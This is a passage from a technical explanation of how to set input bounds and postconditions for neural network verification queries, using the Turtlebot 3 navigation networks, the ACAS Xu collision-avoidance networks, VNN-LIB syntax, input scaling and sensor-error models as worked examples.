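The limits in the toy query, 0.135, 0.185 and 0.2, come from a query that Amir and colleagues wrote for the Turtlebot 3. They based these limits on the robot's size and the length of its steps.

The robot must reach a target without a map of its surroundings, a task called mapless navigation. Seven of its network's nine inputs are lidar readings of up to one metre, taken 30° apart across the half-circle ahead of the robot. The other two are the angle and distance to the target. The network has two hidden layers of 16 ReLU neurons and three outputs, which score the actions forward, left and right. The forward action moves the robot 5 cm. The other two turn it on the spot, so only forward can cause a collision.

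The network has 483 weights and biases, so it is tiny even compared with an ACAS Xu network. The hard part is choosing which inputs the query should cover. Without a map, the robot can meet obstacles in any arrangement, and the query has to describe the dangerous arrangements using only the network's nine inputs.

### From the robot's body to the box

The forward-collision query describes an obstacle straight ahead with free space in every other direction:

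| Input | Bounds | What the bounds stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Front beam | 0.135 to 0.185 m | An obstacle within one step |
| Other six beams | 0.2 to 1 m | Room for any action |
| Distance to target | 0.2 to 1 | The robot has not arrived yet |
| Angle to target | No added limit | The target may lie in any direction |

The lower limit of 0.135 comes from the lidar's position at the centre of the robot. Every reading includes the distance from the centre to the robot's edge, so an obstacle ahead that gave a reading much below 0.135 would have to be inside the robot. The sensor can only just measure this distance, since its minimum range is 12 cm according to ROBOTIS's *LDS-01*, the manufacturer's page on the lidar used for the Turtlebot 3.

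Amir and colleagues report finding the value 0.185 but don't derive it. It equals 0.135, the front beam's reading when the robot touches the obstacle, plus one 5 cm step. If the robot moves forward from a reading of 0.185, it touches the obstacle at the end of the step, and from any closer it hits the obstacle before completing the step.

The study's main text describes the property as not colliding at the next step, but its appendix puts the collision at most two steps away. The arithmetic supports the main text. If a collision took two steps, the network would run again after the first step and might still steer the robot away, so a counterexample to a query about one run would not prove that the robot crashes.

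The limit of 0.2 on the other beams ensures that the robot has a better option. If it turns to face an obstacle that reads 0.2 and then goes forward, the reading falls to 0.15, which still leaves 1.5 cm between the robot and the obstacle. Without this limit, the box would include cases where the robot is blocked on all sides, and the verifier could return one of those as a counterexample. The engineer would then learn little about whether the network prevents avoidable collisions.

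The limit on the target distance similarly excludes robots that have already arrived, since they have no reason to move. The angle needs no such limit, so the box covers every angle. This includes a target directly behind the obstacle, which is probably the hardest case because the training reward encouraged progress towards the target.

Two more queries cover obstacles 30° to the left and 30° to the right, which the front beam can miss. Their bounds need a separate calculation, because a 5 cm step forward brings the robot less than 5 cm closer to an obstacle at an angle. For a round robot with a radius of 0.135 m, the step would cause contact only if the side beam read about 0.176 or less. The Turtlebot is not a perfect disc, and the study uses its actual shape to argue that going forward makes a collision unavoidable in these cases.

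All of these bounds depend on the step length. If a software update made the robot move 8 cm at a time, the front limit would have to rise to 0.215. An UNSAT answer for the old box would still be true of the network, but the box would no longer cover every reading from which one step causes a collision. The limit for the other beams would have to rise too, since a reading of 0.2 would no longer leave room for a step.

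### The score margin

The postcondition says that the network picks forward, which in its plain version means y0 > y1 and y0 > y2.

It is easy to write the postcondition the wrong way round. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) uses a very similar lidar example and defines the postcondition as the set of unsafe outputs, but the formula it gives, max(y1, y2) > y0, describes the wanted behaviour.

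Amir and colleagues had the direction right, and with their margin m the condition became y0 ≥ y1 + m and y0 ≥ y2 + m. They set m to the 75th percentile of the gaps between scores that occurred in practice, the value that three quarters of the gaps do not exceed. For their three training algorithms, this gave 0.042, 1.904 and 4.821. The values differ so much because the algorithms give the scores different meanings. For example, one trains the network to estimate future reward and another trains it to express a preference among actions, so their scores need not be on the same scale.

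The margin doesn't affect what the robot does, so a large one weakens the UNSAT answers. In the toy network, with the upper limit on f raised to 0.21, the robot goes forward at f = 0.21, s = 0.2, where y = 0. If the engineer required y ≥ 0.1 instead of y ≥ 0, the answer for the same box would be UNSAT, because y never rises above 0 there, but the robot would still drive into the obstacle.

For the Turtlebot, UNSAT therefore rules out only collisions in which the network's chosen action leads the alternatives by at least m. About three quarters of the observed gaps were no larger than m, so the query could miss a collision even when the lead is of ordinary size. To prove safety, an engineer should set m to zero, or slightly below zero to allow for rounding. The larger margin is better suited to finding faults that are clearly not borderline.

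### What the queries found

The study trained its networks by reinforcement learning, in which a network improves by trial and error in a simulator. The reward was +1 for reaching the target and −1 for a collision, with smaller amounts for progress along the way. All 780 networks, or policies, had reached the target in at least 96% of attempts during training, so their success rates gave little reason to prefer one over another.

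The verifier nevertheless found that 752 of them violated at least one of the three collision properties. The table shows how many of each algorithm's 260 policies did so.

| Training algorithm | Left | Forward | Right | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 259 | 248 | 258 | 260 |
| Reinforce | 255 | 254 | 252 | 256 |
| PPO | 196 | 197 | 207 | 236 |

DDQN learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring, Reinforce adjusts the policy directly, and PPO combines the two ideas. Only 28 policies passed all three queries, of which PPO produced 24, Reinforce four and DDQN none. PPO looks safer here, but the margins differed between algorithms, which complicates the comparison. The policies are also not fully independent, because each of an algorithm's 52 random seeds contributed five policies, saved after different amounts of training.

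A 96% success rate is compatible with these results. The success rate is an average over the situations encountered in the training arenas, whereas a query is SAT if the policy goes wrong at even one point in the box. The answer is the same whether the policy goes wrong in a millionth of the box or in half of it, so the 752 SAT answers don't measure how often these robots would crash.

Other methods try to measure the size of the unsafe region. Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map all the unsafe inputs of a small network for aircraft collision avoidance. A sampling method covered about 90% of them in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. For an engineer choosing among hundreds of policies that have all failed, such an estimate would be more useful than another SAT result. The estimate would still depend on the box, and converting it to a crash rate would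 also require knowing how often the robot encounters inputs from each part of the box.

Amir and colleagues also tested policies on a physical Turtlebot, and those that verification had marked as poor behaved badly. This is good evidence that the queries detect real faults and not just oddities of the simulator. Some counterexamples might still be impossible in a real room, because the verifier may combine the seven readings in ways that no arrangement of walls would produce.

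The comparison with the gradient attack is easier to interpret, because both methods worked on the same 2,340 queries. The verifier found violations in 2,126 of them, and the attack found violations in 1,421. Of the 919 queries where the attack found none, 705 (77%) did have a violation, so an unsuccessful attack was poor evidence of safety.

That figure depends on how many of the policies were faulty. If most of them had been safe, most unsuccessful attacks would have failed because there was no violation to find. A stronger attack with more starting points would probably have found more violations too.

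### Searching for the distance at which a policy goes forward

A policy can avoid every collision by turning away from anything it detects, but the robot may then take long detours or never pass through a doorway. The three collision queries cannot reveal this problem, because a robot that only turned would pass all of them.

Amir and colleagues measured a policy's caution by varying the upper bound on the front beam and repeating the query. Suppose the front beam may lie between 0.135 and d, and the query is whether the network can choose forward. For a small d, a safe policy gives UNSAT. As d grows, the box includes more distant obstacles, and the answer eventually changes to SAT. The value of d where it changes is the shortest front distance at which the policy can choose forward.

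Binary search can find the value of d at which the answer changes, because the boxes are nested. The box for d = 0.3 lies inside the box for d = 0.5, so any input that gives SAT for the first also gives SAT for the second. UNSAT at 0.5 therefore implies UNSAT at 0.3. As d increases, the answer can change only once, from UNSAT to SAT. Each query at the midpoint of the remaining range shows which half contains the change.

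For the toy network, the answer is UNSAT at d = 0.185 and SAT at d = 1. The first midpoint, 0.593, gives SAT, so the answer must change below it. The next four midpoints also give SAT, the sixth (0.198) gives UNSAT and the seventh (0.204) gives SAT. After these seven queries, the change is known to lie between 0.198 and 0.204, a range of less than a centimetre. The exact change is at d = 0.2, where the network can first produce y = 0.

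The binary search would be unreliable if each query fixed the front reading at exactly d instead of allowing everything up to d. Those boxes would not overlap, and the network could go forward at 0.3, turn at 0.4 and go forward again at 0.5. The search could then find one of these changes and miss the others. The verifier also has to answer every query, because after a timeout at a midpoint the search can't tell which half to check next.

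One of the study's policies could go forward with an obstacle 0.42 m ahead, while a more cautious one needed 0.88 m. Since the beams reach only one metre, the second policy turns for almost any obstacle it can detect straight ahead. Both distances are far above 0.185 m, so the collision query alone would not distinguish the policies. Which one is better depends on the building. The cautious policy hinders the robot little in a warehouse with wide aisles, but in a furnished flat the robot might hardly get anywhere.

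The distance describes the policy's worst case, so a single unusual combination of side readings and target position is enough to lower it. A policy with a distance of 0.42 m may turn away much earlier in nearly every real encounter.

### How later robot studies set their bounds

The Turtlebot's fixed step makes its front limit simple. Many robots instead have a network that sets the speed, and then the distance at which an obstacle becomes dangerous depends on the network's own output. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) deals with this by putting the speed into the limit. With x as the front reading and v as the speed output, the unsafe condition is

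x − 0.17 < 0.015 v.

At v = 1 the robot needs a front reading of at least 0.185, the same figure as in the Turtlebot study, and at lower speeds it is allowed to be closer to the obstacle. The condition is still linear, so a verifier can handle it, but it no longer separates into a precondition on inputs and a postcondition on outputs. It also needs a lower limit on x, because below 0.17 even a stationary robot would count as unsafe.

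*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) applies the idea to robots controlled by large models that process images and language. Such models are far too big to verify, so a small network with two layers of 32 neurons makes the final choice of action. It receives the lidar readings and a short list of numbers from the large model. The properties must hold whatever those numbers are, much as the Turtlebot query holds for every target angle, so the proof remains valid even if the large model's output is completely wrong for the scene.

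The indoor robot, a Hello Robot Stretch 2, has 11 lidar rays that range from 0 to 3 m. If the three central rays all read 0.2 m or less, the network must not choose forward. If the three leftmost rays do, it must choose neither forward nor left, and if the three rightmost do, neither forward nor right. The robot moves at most 6.3 cm per step, and a reading near zero in this set-up means imminent contact, so the 0.2 m bound gives about three steps of warning, compared with one for the Turtlebot bound.

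Unlike the Turtlebot query, these properties don't constrain the other rays. They are stronger because they also cover cluttered surroundings, but they can conflict. When the three leftmost and the three rightmost rays all read below 0.2 m, the left rule forbids forward and left, and the right rule forbids forward and right. The robot has only those three actions, so no network can satisfy both rules for every scan. A lower limit on the rays on the opposite side, like the Turtlebot's 0.2, would remove the conflict, but the properties would no longer cover narrow gaps. Adding a "stop" action would also remove it.

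The wide ranges also affect how to read the study's results. Corsi and colleagues estimated how much of the input space is safe, instead of asking for a single SAT or UNSAT, and certified 78.9% of it for one version of the indoor policy. A dangerous scan needs two or three neighbouring rays below 0.2 m out of a possible 3 m. If volume is measured evenly over those ranges, the five indoor properties together apply to less than 1% of all scans, and a network that always went forward would count as safe on the other 99%. Much of the uncertified fifth is therefore probably space that the tool could not resolve rather than space where the network misbehaves.

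A more serious problem is the method's tolerance, which allows up to 0.5% of the certified region to be unsafe, with 99.99% confidence that the share is no higher. But 0.5% of the certified region is about 40% as large as the entire region where the properties apply. A separate percentage for each dangerous box would reassure me more than one for the whole input space.

On the physical robot, the researchers paired the network with a shield, a program that replaces unsafe actions in the uncertified region. The robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield, compared with collisions in 27.8% of runs without it. On this robot, the bounds apply to processed readings. Software reduces 1,080 raw measurements to 11 rays and averages each over the last three to five scans, at about ten scans per second. If the robot approaches a wall at the simulator's top speed of 0.25 m/s, the average overstates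 the distance by 2.5 to 5 cm. A reading of 0.2 m can then mean that the wall is only 15 cm away, so the robot loses almost one of its three steps of warning.

Bounds can also come from recorded collisions instead of the robot's dimensions. Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, trained policies for a Turtlebot 3 and a water-monitoring boat and saved the inputs that led to collisions. They drew a box by hand around each input and searched the box for unsafe regions. In the boat example, two readings on one side lie between 0.1 and 0.25, a third lies between 0.3 and 0.47, and the remaining four are at least 0.9. For inputs within these bounds, the boat must not turn left, towards the shore.

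This approach produces boxes around situations the robot has met, which avoids many impossible combinations of readings. It also works for a boat, whose drift makes a limit such as "one step plus the radius" hard to calculate. But it produces no box for a danger that never came up in training. The Turtlebot bounds do not depend on training, so the two methods would work well together.

He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, use much smaller boxes. They take each state that a robot passed through and let every input vary by 0.01 either way, to match the noise used in training. Ignoring the target angle, about 400 billion boxes of that size would fit into the Turtlebot's forward-collision query. For each box, their tool computes guaranteed limits on the speed and turning rate that the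 network can command. The researchers then simulate nine combinations within those limits and count the state as safe if none of them hits anything. The simulations don't prove that the state is safe, because an untested combination within the limits might still cause a collision.

By this measure, 99.1% of the states in simulation were safe, and 99.2% on a physical Clearpath Jackal robot. But the collision rate rose from 1.7% of runs in simulation to 8% on the physical robot. Even in the physical runs that ended in a collision, 91% of the states counted as safe. Most moments before a crash are harmless, so the few dangerous ones barely affect an average over recorded states. The input box in the Turtlebot query covers only those dangerous moments, which is a good reason to base the bounds on the situation rather than on recorded states.

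## Units, input scaling and operating ranges in aircraft collision avoidance

The bounds for the ACAS Xu networks are harder to interpret than those in the Turtlebot query, which are distances in metres that anyone can compare with the robot. The ACAS Xu measurements are in feet, radians and feet per second, but the networks that most verifiers use take all of them rescaled to small numbers. An engineer has to describe the encounter in physical units and then convert every limit correctly.

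### Five inputs, five scores and 45 networks

ACAS Xu originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. The neural networks could replace this table with less than 3 megabytes, as Katz and colleagues explain. Each network has five inputs:

| Input | Symbol | Unit | Operating range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | ρ | ft | 0 to 60,760 |
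| Direction of the intruder, measured from the aircraft's own heading | θ | rad | −π to π |
| Heading of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading | ψ | rad | −π to π |
| Own speed | v_own | ft/s | 100 to 1,200 |
| Intruder's speed | v_int | ft/s | 0 to 1,200 |

Both angles are measured anticlockwise, so a positive θ means the intruder is on the left. The aircraft fly in the same direction when ψ is 0 and in opposite directions when ψ is π or −π. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) takes the operating ranges from the networks' training ranges. When the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, the system advises clear of conflict without running a network.

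The first of the five output scores is for the "clear of conflict" advisory, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3.

The advice also depends on the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The developers chose five values for the previous advisory and nine for the time, from 0 to 100 seconds, and trained one network for each of the 45 combinations. For example, N2,3 is the network for a previous advisory of weak left and 5 seconds to loss of separation. Both values are fixed for each network, so a query needs no bounds for them. But when 30 seconds remain, other software has to choose between the networks for 20 and 40 seconds, and a query about one network does not cover that choice.

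### From a sentence to a box

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties, each with a one-sentence description and a list of limits. The table gives four of these properties and uses the operating range for any limit missing from the list.

| | Property 1 | Property 3 | Property 4 | Property 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | 55,947.691 to 60,760 | 1,500 to 1,800 | 1,500 to 1,800 | 12,000 to 62,000 |
| θ | any | −0.06 to 0.06 | −0.06 to 0.06 | 0.7 to π, or −π to −0.7 |
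| ψ | any | 3.10 to π | 0 | −π to −π + 0.005 |
| v_own | 1,145 to 1,200 | 980 to 1,200 | 1,000 to 1,200 | 100 to 1,200 |
| v_int | 0 to 60 | 960 to 1,200 | 700 to 800 | 0 to 1,200 |
| Wanted output | clear-of-conflict score at most 1,500 | clear of conflict not lowest | clear of conflict not lowest | clear of conflict lowest |

Property 1, about a distant and slow intruder, gives only a minimum distance, a minimum own speed and a maximum intruder speed. The operating range has to supply the maximum distance, maximum own speed and minimum intruder speed, because a verifier needs finite limits to build its relaxations and the training data does not extend beyond that range.

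**Property 3** concerns an intruder directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. It defines "directly ahead" as within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) to either side, and "towards" as a heading ψ between 3.10 and π radians. This heading range covers only one side of head-on, so it excludes an intruder at ψ = −3.12, which is also flying almost straight at the aircraft.

The aircraft close at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so they would meet in less than a second. Bak and Tran's model of the system updates the advice once a second. At equal altitude, a turn would come too late to help. An UNSAT answer to property 3 is therefore evidence that the network responds sensibly to an obvious threat, but not that the aircraft would escape.

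In Property 4, the intruder is ahead and flying away, but more slowly than the aircraft behind it. The gap closes at 200 to 500 feet per second, which leaves 3 to 9 seconds and makes a turn worthwhile. However, ψ must equal exactly 0, so the input box has no width in that dimension and an UNSAT answer does not cover even ψ = 0.001. A real sensor reading would almost never be exactly 0, so the proof covers almost none of the encounters in the property's verbal description. A bound such as −0.02 to 0.02 would fit that description better.

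As worded, **Property 6** requires the network to advise clear of conflict if the intruder is sufficiently far away, but its input box is much narrower. The box excludes intruders within 40 degrees of the nose on either side and requires the intruder's heading to be within 0.3 degrees of directly opposite. These limits make clear of conflict reasonable advice. If the intruder is 12,000 feet away and 40 degrees off the nose, and both aircraft fly straight, they pass about 7,700 feet apart.

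The gap in θ splits this property's input region into two boxes joined by "or", each with its own queries. The upper distance limit of 62,000 feet is 1,240 feet beyond the operating range. An UNSAT answer still holds within the operating range, but after a SAT answer the engineer would have to check whether the counterexample lies in the extra strip, where the system does not use the network.

### What the verifiers found in 2017 and since

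The table compares the 2017 results with more recent times from *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025). They ran each property on one network with several verifiers, and the last column gives the times for nnenum, the fastest of these. The 2017 times are totals over all the networks with an answer.

| Property | Networks in 2017 | Answer in 2017 | Time in 2017 | nnenum, one network |
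|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 41 UNSAT, 4 timeouts | 110 hours | 4 s |
| 2 | 36 | 35 SAT, 1 UNSAT | 23 hours | 4 s |
| 3 | 42 | UNSAT | 7.8 hours | 4 s |
| 4 | 42 | UNSAT | 3.5 hours | 4 s |
| 5 | 1 | UNSAT | 5.4 hours | 4 s |
| 6 | 1 | UNSAT | 50 hours | 7 s |
| 7 | 1 | timeout | – | 119 s |
| 8 | 1 | SAT | 11 hours | 4 s |
| 9 | 1 | UNSAT | 28 hours | 6 s |
| 10 | 1 | UNSAT | 5.5 hours | 4 s |

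Property 7 is that the network never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large. Its input box covers the entire operating range, which helps explain why the 2017 verification attempt timed out. nnenum has since found a counterexample, so N1,9 can advise a strong turn 100 seconds before the aircraft lose vertical separation.

The size of the box explains part of the difference in running time between the other properties. Property 6 covers about one part in 2,000 of the operating range and took 50 hours, while property 3 covers about one part in 40 million and took 11 minutes per network. But property 5 has a smaller box than property 3 and still took more than five hours.

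The annual competition includes more queries than the 2017 study did. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) confirms that properties 5 to 10 each concern a single network. The other 180 of the 186 queries apply properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks. Katz and colleagues had left out 15 of these combinations, including properties 3 and 4 on N1,7, N1,8 and N1,9. Those three networks cover situations where the previous advisory is clear of conflict and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least 60 more seconds. An intruder that passes within one second is then no threat, so it is sensible to advise the aircraft to carry on.

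If the 2017 answers are right, at least six of the 47 SAT answers in the 2026 competition come from the 15 added queries. This doesn't affect comparisons between tools, but 47 is too high a count of the faults in ACAS Xu.

### Where 55,947.691 feet comes from

Distances in the tens of thousands and angles of at most π make awkward inputs for the same network, so the developers rescaled the data before training. For each input, they subtracted a typical value and divided by the width of the range:

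scaled value = (original value − mean) / range.

MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a worked example from the company behind MATLAB, lists the constants for the competition's version of the networks:

| Quantity | Mean | Range | Operating range after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | 19,791.091 | 60,261 | −0.3284 to 0.6799 |
| θ and ψ | 0 | 2π | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| v_own | 650 | 1,100 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
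| v_int | 600 | 1,200 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Each output score | 7.52 | 373.95 | – |

The code in MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* has the same input constants and gives the output constants more precisely, as 7.51888 and 373.94992.

With these constants, the strange thresholds in property 1 turn out to be round numbers:

- 0.6 × 60,261 + 19,791.091 = 55,947.691 ft
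- 0.45 × 1,100 + 650 = 1,145 ft/s
- −0.45 × 1,200 + 600 = 60 ft/s

The speed limits in property 3 also fit the pattern, since 980 and 960 feet per second both become 0.3 after scaling. Katz and colleagues do not explain their thresholds, but it seems clear that someone chose these limits in scaled units and then converted them to feet per second. The output limit was probably chosen in the original units, since it is a round 1,500 there and becomes 3.9911 after scaling.

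How much a proof means depends partly on where its input bounds come from. The Turtlebot's limit of 0.185 metres follows from the robot's size and step length, so a reading just outside the box is less dangerous for a physical reason. Property 1's threshold of 55,947.691 feet doesn't correspond to any physical change in flight. A proof of the property does not cover a slow intruder at 50,000 feet, where an engineer would presumably want the same behaviour.

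### The same property as a VNN-LIB query

In 2017 the ACAS Xu properties had no file format of their own. *DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) reports that the properties were written directly into the verifier's code, so other teams had to convert them before running their own tools. The early draft of VNN-LIB borrowed its syntax from SMT-LIB, a format for general logic solvers. X_0 stood for the first input and Y_0 for the first output only by convention. A network could have only one flat list of inputs and one of outputs.

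Version 2.0, the latest, has the author declare the network and the shapes of its inputs and outputs, as in the toy query. Property 1 looks like this, again without the line for the version number:

```
(declare-network acas
  (declare-input X real [5])
  (declare-output Y real [5]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.6))        ; distance >= 55947.691 ft
(assert (<= X[0] 0.679858))   ; distance <= 60760 ft
(assert (>= X[1] -0.5))       ; any direction
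(assert (<= X[1] 0.5))
(assert (>= X[2] -0.5))       ; any heading
(assert (<= X[2] 0.5))
(assert (>= X[3] 0.45))       ; own speed >= 1145 ft/s
(assert (<= X[3] 0.5))        ; own speed <= 1200 ft/s
(assert (>= X[4] -0.5))       ; intruder speed >= 0 ft/s
(assert (<= X[4] -0.45))      ; intruder speed <= 60 ft/s
(assert (>= Y[0] 3.991125))   ; score above 1500
```

The last line describes the violation. Two of the limits are rounded so that the query covers slightly more than the property requires. Rounding the other way would leave a thin strip of inputs unchecked.

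Only property 1 needs the output constants. The other nine compare scores with one another, and scaling does not change the order of the scores because all five share the same mean and range.

Only the comments relate the numbers in this file to an aircraft, and a verifier ignores them. The older NNet format, in which the ACAS Xu networks first appeared, stores the minimum, maximum, mean and range of every input at the top of the network file. VNN-LIB has no field for these values. According to Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey (2024), in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, it also allows no variables other than the network's inputs and outputs, so a query cannot declare a distance in feet and define X[0] from it.

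Version 2.0 does allow sums and products, so one could undo the scaling within a constraint:

```
(assert (>= (+ (* 60261 X[0]) 19791.091) 55947.691))
```

This keeps the physical limit visible, though the author still has to work out the reverse conversion and repeat it for each limit.

### The embedding gap

Researchers call this mismatch the embedding gap. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* distinguishes the problem space, where people state requirements (here in feet and radians), from the embedding space, where the network works with numbers that often have no direct meaning. The complete program converts a measurement, runs the network and converts the result back. A proof about the network applies to the complete program only if the query used the same conversions.

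Mistakes are easy to make because a verifier accepts any numbers, and it may return a correct answer to a query that makes no physical sense. The ACAS Xu networks are available in two versions, one for scaled inputs and one for physical units. If an engineer gives the scaled limits of property 1 to the physical version, the query describes an intruder about 20 centimetres away. If the engineer gives the physical limits to the scaled version, the intruder is about 3.4 billion feet away, well beyond the Moon.

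Mixing the two units in one query is worse. No input can satisfy both a lower limit of 55,947.691 and an upper limit of 0.6799, so the answer is UNSAT for any network.

*ACAS Xu Collision Avoidance*, a tutorial for the NNV verifier, wrongly describes the third input as the angle to the aircraft relative to the intruder's heading. The input is actually the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's. For an intruder directly ahead and flying straight toward the aircraft, the tutorial's definition gives 0 instead of π. If the intruder is flying straight away, it gives π instead of 0. An engineer who relied on this definition would therefore confuse an approaching intruder with a departing one.

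MathWorks describes the first number in a network's file name as the index for the time to loss of separation, but its example uses that number for the previous advisory. A reader who followed the description would test property 10 on N5,4 instead of N4,5. MathWorks also multiplies the final layer by −1 so that the highest score indicates the chosen advisory, which reverses the meaning of any output constraint copied from elsewhere.

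### Moving the conversion into the network or the specification

One remedy is to build the scaling into the first layer. If that layer computes W(x − mean)/range + b, the same result comes from dividing each weight by the range of its input and adjusting the bias:

(W/range) x + (b − W · mean/range).

For own speed, a weight w becomes w/1,100, and the bias falls by 650w/1,100. The new network accepts speed in feet per second, has no extra neurons, and computes the same function apart from rounding. MathWorks does the reverse to convert its physical-unit networks into the competition's version.

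CAISAR, Alberti and colleagues' platform, automates a similar idea. The engineer writes the property in physical units and the scaling formulas, and CAISAR adds the formulas to the network as extra operations. This caused verifiers more trouble than changing the weights should. CAISAR handles each input separately, whereas verifiers work best on whole lists of numbers. The verifier PyRAT solved properties 4, 6, 9 and 10 in their scaled form but timed out on all four when the scaling was inside the network. Another verifier, nnenum, usually stayed within a few seconds but crashed on three properties.

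The Python version of Marabou returned counterexamples to properties 4, 5 and 9, although none exist. Alberti and colleagues found an inconsistency between this version and the main Marabou program and reported it to the developers. Running the network on each returned input would have exposed the error, so this check is worth doing routinely.

Daggitt and colleagues object to workarounds that merge several networks into one file, because engineers then verify something other than what they deploy. The same objection applies here if the aircraft runs the original network and a separate program does the scaling. The network and the scaling program could each be correct on their own but use different constants.

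Vehicle, a specification language, converts the property instead of changing the network. *Vehicle* (2024) illustrates this with a car controller whose safety limits are in metres. The user writes a `normalise` function in the specification, and the compiler solves the equations that link physical values to network inputs. It then produces ordinary VNN-LIB queries and translates any counterexample back into physical units. The method works only if the compiler can reverse the conversion, which is easy for subtraction and division by a constant.

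The compiler turned all ten ACAS Xu properties into 42 queries in 0.47 seconds. It produces that many because it expands every "or" mechanically. Property 8 alone accounts for 16 queries, although three are enough if a person simplifies it first. With current solving times, the extra queries are a minor drawback compared with converting the properties by hand.

But the compiler converts correctly only if it is given the right constants. The Vehicle tutorial checks property 3, and its comments label distances as metres and speeds as metres per second, although the values are in feet and feet per second. It also calculates each range as the maximum minus the minimum and sets the minimum own speed to 0, which gives a divisor of 1,200 instead of the 1,100 the networks use. As a result, the network receives the intended speeds of 980 to 1,200 feet per second as 952.5 to about 1,154, and speeds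 above that go unchecked.

The tutorial reports a counterexample with an own speed of 980, which the network would have received as 952.5, below the property's limit. The network is N1,7, one of the three that Katz and colleagues excluded, so the property would probably fail there even with the right divisor. Vehicle's type checker detects an input list of the wrong length, but it could not have detected any of these errors.

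A simple safeguard is to run a few encounters at the corners of the box through the conversion code that will run on the aircraft, and compare the results with the limits in the query. For the tutorial's property, the aircraft's code would convert an own speed of 980 to 0.3, while the specification would give 0.275.

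## Bounds for sensor error, sensor faults and camera conditions

The input bounds can be wrong even when the units are converted correctly, because a sensor's reading differs from the quantity it measures. The toy query covers front readings between 0.135 and 0.185 metres. If the lidar can be off by a centimetre, it may read 0.19 metres for an obstacle 0.18 metres away. That reading lies outside these bounds, so the UNSAT answer does not cover it. An engineer who wants a proof about obstacles has to work out every reading those obstacles can produce.

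### Independent errors and shared bias

Let r_i be the exact value for sensor i and x_i the value that the network receives. If each error can be anything up to a, whatever the other errors are, then

r_i − a ≤ x_i ≤ r_i + a,

and the possible readings form a box. Where r_i has a range of its own, the lower limit falls by a and the upper limit rises by a. With a = 1 cm, the toy query's bounds become 0.125 to 0.195 for f and 0.19 to 1.01 for s, and the answer changes to SAT. At f = 0.195 and s = 0.19, both sums inside the ReLUs are negative, so y = 0 and the robot goes forward. The true distances there could be 0.185 and 0.2, with the front reading too long and the side reading too short. The answer stays UNSAT only for errors below 7.5 mm.

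Errors in different readings often have the same cause, however. A timing fault in the lidar could add the same amount b to every distance, so that

x_i = r_i + b

with one value of b for all beams. For fixed distances, the possible readings then form a line through the box, from the corner where every reading is too short to the corner where every reading is too long. The combination that defeated the toy network, one reading too long and the other too short, cannot occur.

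To express this, the engineer makes b an extra input and puts a layer in front of the network that computes each r_i + b. With f and s now standing for the exact distances, the toy network becomes:

- h1 = ReLU(f + s + 2b − 0.5)
- h2 = ReLU(s − f)
- y = h1 − h2

The bias cancels in h2 because it changes both distances equally. Suppose b lies between −0.01 and 0.01. If h1 is active, y = 2f + 2b − 0.5, which is at most −0.11. If h1 is inactive, y = f − s, which is at most −0.015 as before. The query is therefore UNSAT. It stays UNSAT for any shared bias below 6.5 cm, nearly nine times the limit for independent error.

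The new layer only adds numbers, so it introduces no ReLUs to split, and the engineer can merge it into the first layer's weights. Most sensors have both a shared offset b and a separate error e_i for each input, which gives x_i = r_i + b + e_i, with one limit for b and another for each e_i. It makes sense to try a plain box first, widened by the sum of the two limits, because an UNSAT result for that box covers every combination of the errors. The extra variable is worth adding when the box gives a counterexample that the sensor could not produce.

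Some sensors have an error proportional to the distance r_i, so the reading is x_i = (1 + g)r_i. For a single recorded situation, r_i is a constant and the formula is linear in g. If r_i can also vary, the formula multiplies two variables, and the verifier has to relax the product or split the range of g into small pieces.

An engineer can also search for the largest error that still gives UNSAT and compare it with the error listed in the sensor's data sheet. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) used Marabou this way on the networks in a fault detector meant to run on board a satellite. They measured how far an input could move before the output became unstable.

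Allowing for sensor error can also prevent a proof. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, divided the possible encounters into small cells and computed which advisories a network could give in each. When they widened the cells to allow for sensor error, the computation took about 100 times as long and no longer proved the system safe. In many cells, the network could now advise either a strong left or a strong right turn, so the analysis could not rule out that the system would keep reversing its advice until the aircraft nearly collided. Part of this failure may come from the error model, which lets the error jump from one extreme to the other between consecutive readings, as a slowly drifting bias would not.

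### Limits that hold only most of the time

Data sheets often give a standard deviation instead of a hard limit. If the error follows a normal distribution, a single reading stays within three standard deviations 99.73% of the time. A proof using three standard deviations as the bounds applies only when all the readings are inside the box at once, which has probability 0.9973^n for n independent errors.

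| Readings | All within three standard deviations | Standard deviations needed for 99.73% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.73% | 3.00 |
| 7 | 98.1% | 3.55 |
| 100 | 76.3% | 4.20 |
| 305 | 43.8% | 4.44 |

With seven beams and ten runs a second, at least one reading would fall outside the box about every five seconds. The network may still act correctly on those runs, so UNSAT over the three-deviation box means that, in a given physical situation, the network acts correctly at least 98.1% of the time.

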